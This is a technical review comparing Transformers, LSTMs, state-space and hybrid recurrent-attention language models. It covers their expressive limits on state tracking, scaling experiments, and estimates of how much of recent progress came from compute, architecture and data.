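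This probably rules out a shell game with five cups, in which the model reads a list of swaps and has to say where each cup ends up. The order of the swaps matters, unlike the order of the flips in parity. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this game is as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, a class that contains $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no Transformer or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can solve the game for lists of every length. Tracking variables through a program is at least as hard, and so is tracking a chess board when the moves are given only as pairs of squares.

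Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also tested this by training models to combine permutations of five objects. A one-layer recurrent network learned the task at every length they tried. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the strings got longer, and the Transformer needed at least as many as the other two. All three also needed more layers on an easier task that lies within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so part of the problem may be that a solution exists but is hard to learn.

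The theorem is about unlimited length, so a deep Transformer may still do well on the lengths people use. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that Transformer language models trained on permutations learn methods that work, one of which closely resembles the parallel scan. Since a scan needs so few rounds, a model with dozens of layers could in principle handle long inputs.

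### Written reasoning as a recurrence

A Transformer can also get around the limit by writing down intermediate results. Suppose three cups stand in the order A, B, C. After swapping the first two, the model writes "B A C". After swapping the last two, it writes "B C A". For each step it needs only the last order it wrote and the next swap. The model reads its output back as input, so the text serves as a hidden state. A 32-layer model that writes down 1,000 such steps passes the result through its layers at least 1,000 times.

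*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much this adds depends on the number of written steps. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a Transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the Transformer can solve any task that requires only keeping track of which of a finite set of states applies after each symbol, including parity and the shell game. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the Transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. The proofs of what Transformers can do assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), such proofs typically have the Transformer imitate a simple computer one step at a time, writing the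 machine's state into the text.

This form of recurrence is narrower than an LSTM's. Only the chosen token goes from the top of the network back to the bottom, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits. It is also slow, and in the example model 10,000 tokens of reasoning add 5 GB to the cache. If the training text already has the steps written out, though, the Transformer can process all of it in parallel, because it doesn't have to compute the earlier steps itself.

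A trained Transformer may fail at a task that Transformers have been proved able to do. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 swaps between rooms. Three models solved all five by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one. The test is small, but it shows that some models can track a state through 1,000 updates with written reasoning, while many still lose track.

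The 2017 Transformer produced its output one token at a time, but it used those tokens only for the answer. Today's Transformers that write out their reasoning also use them as working memory, and in this respect they are closer to recurrent networks than the original was.

### Mixing the two kinds of layer

Since attention is good at recall and recurrence keeps memory small, combining the two kinds of layer is an obvious compromise. Arora and colleagues gave fewer than 10 percent of a convolutional model's layers a way to look up repeated pairs, and found that the model could then predict text better than their Transformer.

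*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, tested such a mixture at a much larger scale. Three quarters of the layers in its 7-billion-weight model are Gated DeltaNet layers, which use the matrix-state recurrence that combines decay with the delta rule. The rest use attention. The table compares what different kinds of layer store after 32,768 tokens and includes an LSTM layer of width 4,096 for comparison.

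| Layer | Numbers stored |
|---|---|
| Standard attention | 268 million |
| Attention whose heads share keys and values in groups of four | 67 million |
| The same, limited to the last 4,096 tokens | 8.4 million |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.55 million |
| LSTM | 0.008 million |

The Gated DeltaNet layer stores 68 times as many numbers as the LSTM layer, but still far fewer than an attention layer. Replacing 24 of the example model's 32 attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers would shrink its memory at 100,000 tokens from 52 GB to about 13 GB, nearly all of it in the eight remaining attention layers.

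The mixture can also do things that neither kind of layer can do alone. *Olmo Hybrid* gives the example of a program that stores a long list of bits, swaps five variables many times, and then uses one of them to look up a bit. Recurrent layers can track the swaps, and attention can look up the bit. In small experiments, the hybrid stayed accurate as the programs got longer, while a Transformer and a purely recurrent model got worse.

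The team compared the full-sized hybrid with Olmo 3, a Transformer of nearly the same size. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49 percent fewer. This is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5 on web text and 2 on MMLU. On a test of finding and using information in texts of about 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method of adapting to long texts. With a newer method, the hybrid scored 85.0. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher, 95.8 to 92.8.

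However, the Olmo 3 layers that the recurrence replaced looked back over only a short window. Both models had full attention in just a quarter of their layers, so the result shows that recurrent layers beat short-window attention, not that they beat full attention in every layer. Despite the theory about tracking variables, the hybrid also scored lower than Olmo 3 on coding tests after the main training run, 17.1 to 19.6. It moved slightly ahead, 32.9 to 32.1, only after a further stage of training in which some of its data and settings differed.

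### Which large models are hybrids

The best-known hybrids come from Chinese developers, who publish their designs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't say what layers their leading models use.

| Model | Released | Recurrent or linear-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 7 in 8 |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 3 in 4 |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 3 in 4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | None |
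| Olmo Hybrid | 2026 | 3 in 4 |

Moonshot AI built Kimi Linear as a test model with 48 billion weights and has since used its design in the far larger Kimi K3. K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and room for a million tokens of text, according to Kimi's announcement. It uses Kimi Delta Attention, a variant of Gated DeltaNet with finer control over what the state forgets. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. K3 activates about 104 billion weights for each token, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, more than ten times as many as any earlier hybrid on the Olmo team's list. At a million tokens, a standard cache in the example model would take up 524 GB, so the memory saved by a fixed-size state matters most for models with contexts this long.

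Other developers have adopted similar proportions. The Olmo team lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 as another hybrid. In GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, 34 of the 45 layers appear to use Kimi's mechanism, based on a description in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026).

Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 all leave out the sign reversal that lets Gated DeltaNet solve parity, although including it would add almost no overhead. Their developers seem to have chosen recurrent layers mainly to save memory and time rather than to track state better.

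MiniMax, another Chinese developer, instead returned to full attention in every layer of M2, after using linear attention in most layers of its earlier large models. The company said hybrids had looked as good as full attention in small experiments and on the standard benchmarks, but larger hybrids were clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. It also found the software for linear attention less mature. The recurrent state was more sensitive to low-precision storage, and common ways of speeding up generation, such as reusing stored computation for the start of a text, needed extra work. MiniMax still expected more efficient forms of attention to become more attractive as texts got longer.

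The complaint about software is easier to address, and Moonshot's release of K3 nine months later suggests that a determined developer can do it. K3 also shows that a hybrid can be a strong model at very large scale, but the complaint about reasoning is harder to judge from outside because nobody has published a full-attention model of the same size, trained on the same data, to compare it with.

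## LSTMs and Transformers measured at increasing compute

Hestness and colleagues found that different recurrent language models improve with data at the same rate. To find out whether Transformers improve faster, researchers have to train both kinds of network at several compute budgets and compare their scaling curves.

### How a small difference in exponents adds up

Suppose the loss of both designs levels off at the same value $E$. Above that level, the LSTM's loss falls as $A\,C^{-\alpha}$ and the Transformer's as $B\,C^{-\beta}$. An LSTM trained with compute $C$ matches a Transformer trained with a different amount, $C'$, when

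$$B\,C'^{-\beta} = A\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C' = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,\alpha/\beta}$$

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two budgets:

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is constant. If the Transformer's exponent is larger, the gain grows without limit as $C$ increases. How fast it grows depends on the ratio of the exponents, so a difference of 0.03 has a larger effect when both are small.

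Droppo and Elibol (2021), of Amazon's Alexa division, measured both exponents in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next tenth of a second of sound. The exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer, and both curves levelled off at the same loss. Halving the loss above that level took 63.5 times the compute with LSTMs and 33.7 times with Transformers.

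The gain therefore grows as $C^{0.152}$, or about 1.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. LSTMs were ahead at small sizes, but the Transformer would lead by a factor of 2 at a hundred times the compute budget where the two are level, and by a factor of about 8 at a million times that budget. If compute doubles every six months, a factor of 8 is a delay of eighteen months. The LSTM falls further behind by these numbers, but slowly enough that the counterfactual reading would still be roughly right for speech.

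### The Transformer against Google's translator

The first comparison on text was at a single scale. Vaswani and colleagues compared their Transformer's results with those of a version of Google's LSTM translator that had been further trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | English–German BLEU | Compute | English–French BLEU | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM translator | 24.6 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ | 39.92 | $1.4\times10^{20}$ |
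| Transformer, base | 27.3 | $3.3\times10^{18}$ | 38.1 | $3.3\times10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ | 41.8 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |

On English–German translation, the base Transformer beat Google's 2016 LSTM with a seventh of the compute. On English–French, the big Transformer beat it with a sixth. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) puts the English–French reduction in compute at a factor of 9, because the Transformer had matched the LSTM about 68 percent of the way through training. Compared with a 2014 LSTM translator without attention, the reduction was a factor of 61. Much of the difference between 9 and 61 probably comes from attention, which Google had already added to its LSTM in 2016.

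The ninefold gain also reflects more than the difference in how much arithmetic the two models needed. Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute from training time, the number of chips and the speed of each chip, so the LSTM's total includes operations that its chips could have done in the time they spent waiting for the previous step. And the Transformer came with new training methods that an LSTM could have used too.

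### RNMT+: an LSTM with the newer training methods

Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, tried to separate the effect of the architecture from that of these methods. Their team at Google included two of the Transformer's inventors, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar. Starting from Google's LSTM translator, they added layer normalisation, more dropout, and several attention heads over the source sentence instead of one. They also replaced the encoder's eight LSTM layers, only one of which read in both directions, with six that all did. They used label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for words other than the right one, and had all the GPUs update the weights together, with a step size that rose at the start of training. They called the result RNMT+.

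| Model | English–French BLEU | English–German BLEU | Weights (millions) | Operations per sentence pair (billions) | GPU-hours, English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM translator | 38.95 | 24.67 | 278 | – | – |
| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 27.94 | 375 | 31.2 | 1,920 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 | 379 | 28.1 | 3,840 |

RNMT+ slightly outperformed the Transformer on both language pairs. It made about as many passes through the French data but used fewer operations per sentence, so it needed about 8 percent fewer operations in total. The Transformer's efficiency gain over RNMT+, measured in operations, was therefore a factor of about 1 or slightly less. But the Transformer needed half as much GPU time, because RNMT+ processed fewer sentences per second on each GPU and the team had to train it on 32 GPUs instead of 16.

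The Transformer scored lower here (40.73) than in the original paper (41.8) because Chen and colleagues measured more strictly. They reported the average score over a long stretch of training and did not average the weights of several saved versions of the model.

They then removed the new methods one at a time. RNMT+ lost 1.32 points without synchronised updates, 0.67 without label smoothing and 0.56 with a single attention head. These losses total 2.55 points, more than the 2.05 by which RNMT+ beat Google's original translator, so the effects overlap. Still, the newer methods could plausibly account for the whole improvement. Without layer normalisation, neither RNMT+ nor the Transformer trained stably.

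Chen and colleagues also paired each model's encoder with the other's decoder. A Transformer encoder with an RNMT+ decoder scored 41.12, while an RNMT+ encoder with a Transformer decoder scored 39.92. The Transformer was better at encoding the source sentence, and the recurrent network was better at generating the translation. This slightly complicates the usual account of the Transformer's success, since language models like GPT descend from its decoder.

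In 2018, at around $3\times10^{19}$ operations, the LSTM-based translator RNMT+ could match a Transformer in quality. But RNMT+ still relied on attention to the source, and single sentences are short enough that an LSTM's limited memory is rarely a problem. Each language pair was tested at only one compute budget, so we can't tell which model would have improved faster with more compute.

### What tuning alone can do

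A year earlier, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) had shown how much a comparison between architectures can depend on tuning. Other researchers had published new recurrent cells that seemed to beat the LSTM by a wide margin, including the recurrent highway network, which updates its state several times per word, and a cell that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. Melis and colleagues tuned the LSTM and these two cells with the same automatic tool, which searched over the step size, several kinds of dropout and a few other settings. Tuning one of the LSTMs took about 1,500 trials.

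The table gives perplexity for models with 24 million weights on two small collections of text.

| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM as published in 2014 | 78.4 | – |
| LSTM, tuned | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network, tuned | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Cell from the automated search, tuned | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The old LSTM beat both newer cells. It scored 20 points better than the 2014 model, which had the same size and kind of cell. About 5 of those points came from using one table of word vectors for both input and output, and most of the rest probably came from dropout and tuning. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), independent work from the same summer, reached 57.3 and 65.8 with a standard LSTM and a different training recipe.

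Neither work included a Transformer, but both matter here because a poorly tuned LSTM can look far worse than a good one, and most researchers stopped tuning LSTMs after 2018. However, much of the tuning kept the models from memorising tiny datasets, which is less of a concern for a model trained on a single pass through billions of words.

### Where in a text LSTMs fall behind

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that made scaling laws widely known, also compared LSTMs with Transformers. Both were trained on 1,024-token passages of the same web text. With equal numbers of parameters, excluding embeddings, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens, where more context is available.

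This compares the models by size rather than compute, but the two measures are close. Both designs use each weight about once per token, and attention adds little computation when the model is much wider than about 85 units, as most of these models were.

The result suggests why the Transformer's gain might grow with compute. A small model has plenty to learn from the last few words, which an LSTM uses as well as a Transformer does. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its further improvement has to come from distant text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the predictions of larger Transformers improved more steeply over the course of a passage, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the LSTM exponent for text depends on how long the passages are.

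### A scaling experiment with small models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the scaling exponents for text directly. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on 128-token passages of web text. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven widths and fitted a curve to the best results.

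| Model | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 |
| Transformer with components like those of 2017 | 0.089 |
| Transformer with modern components | 0.093 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of 200), and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4 (a perplexity of about 81). Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2017 and estimate a gain of about 77-fold. They cite two earlier estimates for the same transition, one of 60-fold and one of 20- to 50-fold.

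The ratio of the exponents is 0.72, so the gain grows as $C^{0.28}$ and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain grows much faster than in speech, although the exponents differ by slightly less (0.026 against 0.030).

Improvements to the Transformer since 2017 explain little of why its curve is steeper than the LSTM's. Going back to an older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule barely changed the exponent, and the older version needed only 1.33 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3.

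The models are tiny, though, and the larger gains depend on extrapolation. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest LSTM run took about $10^{17}$ operations. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs roughly eight times that to reach a loss of 4.4, so even the gain of 29 seems to rely partly on extrapolation. A gain of 77 corresponds to an LSTM run of a few times $10^{19}$ operations, several hundred times the largest one measured. Google trained LSTM language models at about that scale in 2016, but nobody trained a matching Transformer.

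Small errors in the exponents can also change the estimate greatly over such a wide range of compute. With the curves held fixed at $10^{16}$ operations, narrowing the gap between the exponents by 25 percent would lower the estimate of all efficiency gains at 2023 budgets about sevenfold, and widening it by 25 percent would raise the estimate about elevenfold. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. They warn that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's curve, noting that the field took years to learn how to scale Transformers.

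A more basic problem is that the LSTM had only one layer at every size. A two-layer LSTM did worse at every scale and had a lower exponent, and Melis and colleagues had found one-layer LSTMs competitive at 10 million weights. But this choice means that the curves reflect differences in depth as well as in how the two architectures handle a sequence. The Transformer gained a layer for every 16 units of width, so the largest had 16 layers, while the LSTM only got wider. At the LSTM's full width of 384, the embedding table for 50,257 tokens takes up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million weights, and the recurrent layer has only 1.2 million.

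One-layer Transformers are also a poor guide to deeper ones. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of their compute curve because of a visible bump where the best model changed from one layer to two. The LSTM had a single layer, so it is hard to know how much of its low exponent is due to recurrence and how much to depth.

The LSTM was also at a disadvantage because training passed its error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer's attention connected all 128 tokens of a passage directly.

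### xLSTM, from 80 million to 7 billion weights

Sepp Hochreiter, who invented the LSTM with Schmidhuber, leads a group that has run much larger experiments. In *xLSTM*, Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) tried to fix what they saw as the LSTM's main faults: it can't easily revise what it has stored, its memory is small, and it has to train step by step. Their design uses two new cells.

The sLSTM addresses the first fault. In an ordinary LSTM, the input gate is at most 1, so a new value can't easily outweigh an old one. The sLSTM's input gate is an exponential, which has no upper limit, and the cell divides its content by the running total of the gates. Suppose it has stored 0.3 with a gate of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. A more important value, 0.9, then arrives with a gate of $e^6 \approx 403$, while the forget gate stays at 1. The cell now holds

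$$\frac{7.4\times0.3 + 403\times0.9}{7.4+403} \approx 0.89$$

so the new value has almost completely replaced the old one. This is a weighted average with exponential weights, much like the softmax in attention. The sLSTM keeps the path from the hidden state to the gates, so it can solve parity, but it can't train in parallel.

The mLSTM removes the LSTM's hidden-to-hidden connections and stores its state as a matrix, which makes it a form of gated linear attention. It can be trained in parallel but fails at the parity task.

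Pöppel and colleagues compared a model made only of mLSTM layers with Llama, a standard Transformer design, after training both on 300 billion tokens.

| Weights | Transformer perplexity | xLSTM perplexity | xLSTM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 15.89 | 14.63 | 7.9% |
| 410 million | 12.19 | 11.31 | 7.2% |
| 840 million | 10.60 | 9.86 | 7.0% |
| 1.4 billion | 9.44 | 8.89 | 5.8% |

The recurrent model was better at every size, but its lead shrank a little as the models grew. Four sizes are too few to tell whether the Transformer would have overtaken it at larger sizes.

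In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested this over a far wider range. They did 672 training runs, 380 of xLSTM and 292 of the Transformer. The models had 80 million to 7 billion weights and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, mostly in passages of 8,192 tokens. Compute budgets ranged from $2.8\times10^{18}$ to $8.5\times10^{22}$ operations, and the largest was almost a million times that of the largest LSTM run by Gundlach and colleagues. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every budget.

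When Beck and colleagues picked the best model size for each compute budget, the xLSTMs and Transformers fell close to a single line relating size to loss, so models of the same size performed about equally well in either design. But the xLSTM's recurrence uses less compute than attention on long passages, so the same budget can train a larger xLSTM. As passages grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the Transformer's best size for a given budget dropped clearly, while the xLSTM's hardly changed.

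If this explanation is right, the advantage should also shrink as models get wider. In a passage of 8,192 tokens, a token has on average about 4,096 others before it. A Transformer block with a width of 768 uses 47 percent of its forward operations to compare tokens and average their values. At a width of 4,096, that share is only 14 percent, so a recurrence that needs less computation has less to save. Longer passages would raise the share again.

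These scaling runs are strong evidence that a recurrent network can keep up with a Transformer as compute grows, but weaker evidence about the LSTM, because all the recurrent layers were mLSTMs, whose gates ignore the previous hidden state. The training recipe came from an earlier xLSTM model, which may have favoured the xLSTM, and the Transformer used full attention without any of the newer methods for making it more efficient. Several of the researchers, including Hochreiter, work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. They compared the models by average loss on held-out text, which can hide a weakness at looking up information.

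ParaRNN is still the best large-scale evidence on cells whose gates use the hidden state. Its LSTM was behind the Transformer at 400 million weights but slightly ahead at 7 billion, where it reached a lower perplexity with the same number of weights and tokens. This trend is the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues' exponents predict. The largest LSTM took about $6\times10^{21}$ operations to train, and at that budget their fitted curves would give the Transformer a roughly 300-fold gain.

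### What surrounds the cell

These results conflict less if the LSTM's weakness comes partly from the architecture around it. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM lacked a Transformer's residual connections, normalisation, MLPs and stacked layers, while ParaRNN's had all of them.

Pöppel and colleagues tested the idea at one size by turning a plain LSTM into an xLSTM step by step and training each version on 15 billion tokens.

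| Model | Weights (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stack of LSTM layers | 608 | 2,417.86 |
| … with residual connections and layer normalisation | 506 | 35.46 |
| … plus an MLP after each LSTM layer | 506 | 26.01 |
| … plus exponential gates (now an sLSTM) | 427 | 17.70 |
| … plus a matrix state in seven of every eight layers | 408 | 13.48 |
| Transformer (Llama) for comparison | 407 | 14.25 |

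The plain stack essentially failed to train. Wu and colleagues had the same problem at Google, so their translator uses residual connections from the third layer up. The large drop in the second row shows that a deep LSTM needs these connections, but it doesn't measure how much they would help a shallow LSTM that already works. The MLPs lowered perplexity by another 27 percent without increasing the number of weights.

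Even with the complete block around it, the standard cell scored 26.01, far behind the Transformer's 14.25. Changes to the cell closed the rest of the gap. This evidence suggests that the LSTM's disadvantage comes partly from what surrounds the cell, and that much of the rest comes from the cell's small memory and weak gates.

Other experiments suggest that more of the gap comes from the rest of the network around the recurrent cell. At around 400 million weights, ParaRNN's LSTM was only 8 percent behind its Transformer in perplexity, and the GRU that Mishra and colleagues trained step by step was 11 percent behind. The LSTM in the table was 83 percent behind. Less tuning may have hurt its result, since it was only an intermediate step toward the xLSTM. ParaRNN's cell also had a short convolution in front of it, which gives direct access to the last few tokens.

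The trends with compute also roughly follow the amount of Transformer-like structure around the cell.

| Recurrent model | Around the cell | Change in the Transformer's gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM of Gundlach and colleagues | Nothing, a single layer | Grows 1.9-fold |
| LSTM of Droppo and Elibol | Several layers with residual connections and normalisation | Grows 1.4-fold |
| ParaRNN's LSTM | The same, plus MLPs and a convolution | Seems to shrink |

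This pattern is suggestive, but the experiments also differ in their data, the length of their passages and their compute, which varies by a factor of tens of thousands. A proper test would train the same LSTM cell with and without the block at several compute budgets, which none of these groups did.

If the explanation holds, the Transformer's faster improvement comes largely from parts other than attention. Residual connections, layer normalisation and MLPs were all available by 2016, so researchers could have built LSTMs with them then. The main obstacle would have been speed, since they would have had to train dozens of recurrent layers one token at a time.

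## How much of the progress came from compute, architecture and data

Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer was one of several changes that improved language models over the past decade. Training compute grew about a millionfold, and researchers found better training text, optimisers and ways to choose a model's size. The claim about scale, read attributively, is that most of the improvement came from compute.

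### A scaling law with the year in it

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to divide the credit using published results. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They collected 231 models with a known size, amount of training data, publication date and perplexity on Penn Treebank or one of two collections of Wikipedia text. They started from a scaling law that treats the number of weights $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ separately:

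$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Then they assumed that weights and tokens both become more useful every year, at a constant rate. They replaced $N$ and $D$ with

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

where $Y$ is the year of publication and $Y_0$ a reference year. If a 2020 model predicts text better than a 2015 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the fit puts the difference down to better methods. Compute is about $6ND$, so the two rates add up. If the need for weights halved every 24 months and the need for data every 12, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months.

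Ho and colleagues also found a halving time of roughly eight months, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 22 months. The estimate combines many variants of the formula, and their preferred variant gives 6.1 months. The central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Halving every 22 months would give only about a 30-fold gain, and halving every 2 months would give a gain of more than $10^{16}$, which is hard to believe. Ho and colleagues are themselves sceptical of the fast end of the interval, and they note that no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

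Physical compute grew an estimated millionfold or so over the same period. By that estimate, compute accounts for 58 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, and better methods account for 42 percent.

They also estimated each cause's share of the progress with Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the causes in every possible order and averages what each contributes. By this measure, compute accounts for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in perplexity and better methods for 5 to 40 percent. Between an early Transformer of 2018 and GPT-3, for example, 63 percent of the improvement came from a larger model, 30 percent from more data and 7 percent from using data more efficiently.

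By the same calculation, larger models account for 83 percent of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to the 2018 Transformer. But the main formula has no term for architecture, so any gain from the switch could only appear as part of the yearly trend. In a separate fit with such a term, Transformers had a 5.4 percent lower loss. At a budget of $10^{25}$ operations, that is equivalent to using 9.6 times as much compute (90 percent interval 4.3 to 34.5), and it makes up about 23 percent of all progress in methods.

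### Labs choose their budgets

The formula assumes that every lab has equally good methods in a given year. Parker Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is false, and that the assumption biases the result if a lab's methods influence how much data or compute it uses.

Suppose the lab with the best methods already leads and sees no need for a huge dataset, while a weaker lab uses more data to catch up. The largest datasets are then paired with mediocre methods, and a fit that ignores the difference in methods underestimates how much extra data helps. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by the exponent for data, so an exponent that is too low makes progress look too fast. If the best labs also have the largest datasets, progress looks too slow. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress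 of 45 percent a year was estimated as 93 percent when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was −0.5, and as 16.5 percent when it was 0.5.

Experiments that vary the data while keeping the method fixed can't have this bias. Whitfill cites an exponent of about 0.37 from such experiments, whereas Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. His first estimate is that they may have overstated the rate about ninefold. This would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, because the correction divides the logarithm of the gain by nine.

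A correction that large is probably too much. Ho and colleagues left out $E$, the irreducible part of the loss, and this alone lowers the fitted exponent. For example, if the loss is 2.8, of which 1.8 is irreducible, and the exponent is 0.37, a hundred times the data lowers the loss to 1.98. A curve without $E$ would fit those two points with an exponent of only 0.075. It would also understate the yearly improvement in a similar way, so the ratio of the yearly improvement to the exponent would change much less. Ho and colleagues report that including $E$ made little difference to the halving time.

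Whitfill says the two exponents could differ for many reasons other than selection. Still, Anson Ho, reviewing the evidence in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Two changes with most of the gain

Experiments avoid this problem by changing only the method. Gundlach and colleagues added up the gains from their own experiments and other published work, extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget of $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations.

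| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares have to use logarithms: $\ln 352 / \ln 3{,}360$ is 5.86/8.12, or 72 percent.

The figure of 352 depends on the long extrapolation from small one-layer LSTMs, and a 25 percent error in the gap between the exponents could put the total between 485 and 35,860. The first gain might also have been much smaller if the LSTM had residual connections and MLPs around it.

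The second change corrected how researchers divided a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into the model. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model about 5.4 times larger and the data only 1.9 times larger. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained to test it. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the earlier rule was wrong because Kaplan's team used small models, left embeddings out of the weight count, and took equally long to raise the learning rate at the start of every run.

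Putting the 2023 budget into the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use gives two very different models:

| Rule | Weights | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 2.12 |

A model that follows the Chinchilla rule would reach a loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute than one that follows the earlier rule. The two rules agree at around $5\times10^{18}$ operations and diverge above that, so the gain is a factor of about 1.8 at $10^{21}$ operations and 7 at $10^{23}$. The calculation assumes that developers followed the earlier rule and then switched to the Chinchilla rule, but for many models only the developers know whether they did.

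The remaining factor of 2.6 is mostly an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts layers. The rest comes from the newer Transformer components, which together gave only a 1.33-fold gain, although their separate gains in a small Transformer multiply to 3.55. Removing one modern part from a model designed around it can make that part look more important than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

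### Progress relative to what?

Ho and colleagues attribute 23 percent of the progress in methods to the Transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent. Much of the difference comes from how they treat scale. Ho and colleagues assume that a Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size, which makes the gain nearly constant, at 8.4 for $10^{22}$ operations and 9.6 for $10^{25}$. If the true gain grows faster than that, the growth appears in their fit as new progress in later years.

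The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a hypothetical in which everyone switches to Transformers in 2018 and then only makes them larger. If the advantage over LSTMs is ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the formula gives a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody has invented anything since 2018.

Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can determine whether there is any measured progress. They take a series of modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, trained with more compute each year. For the same models, the gain grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays constant at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

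The gain from algorithms depends as much on the amount of compute as on the baseline. At $10^{16}$ operations, the estimated total gain is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law over ten years. A researcher with a small budget therefore benefited far less from the past decade's ideas than a large company did.

Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the exponents differ or change over time. These predicted held-out results about as well as the main formula, so we can't tell from the published results whether gains grow with scale. Dropping the Transformers from the data to look at progress in older architectures made the estimate too noisy to use.

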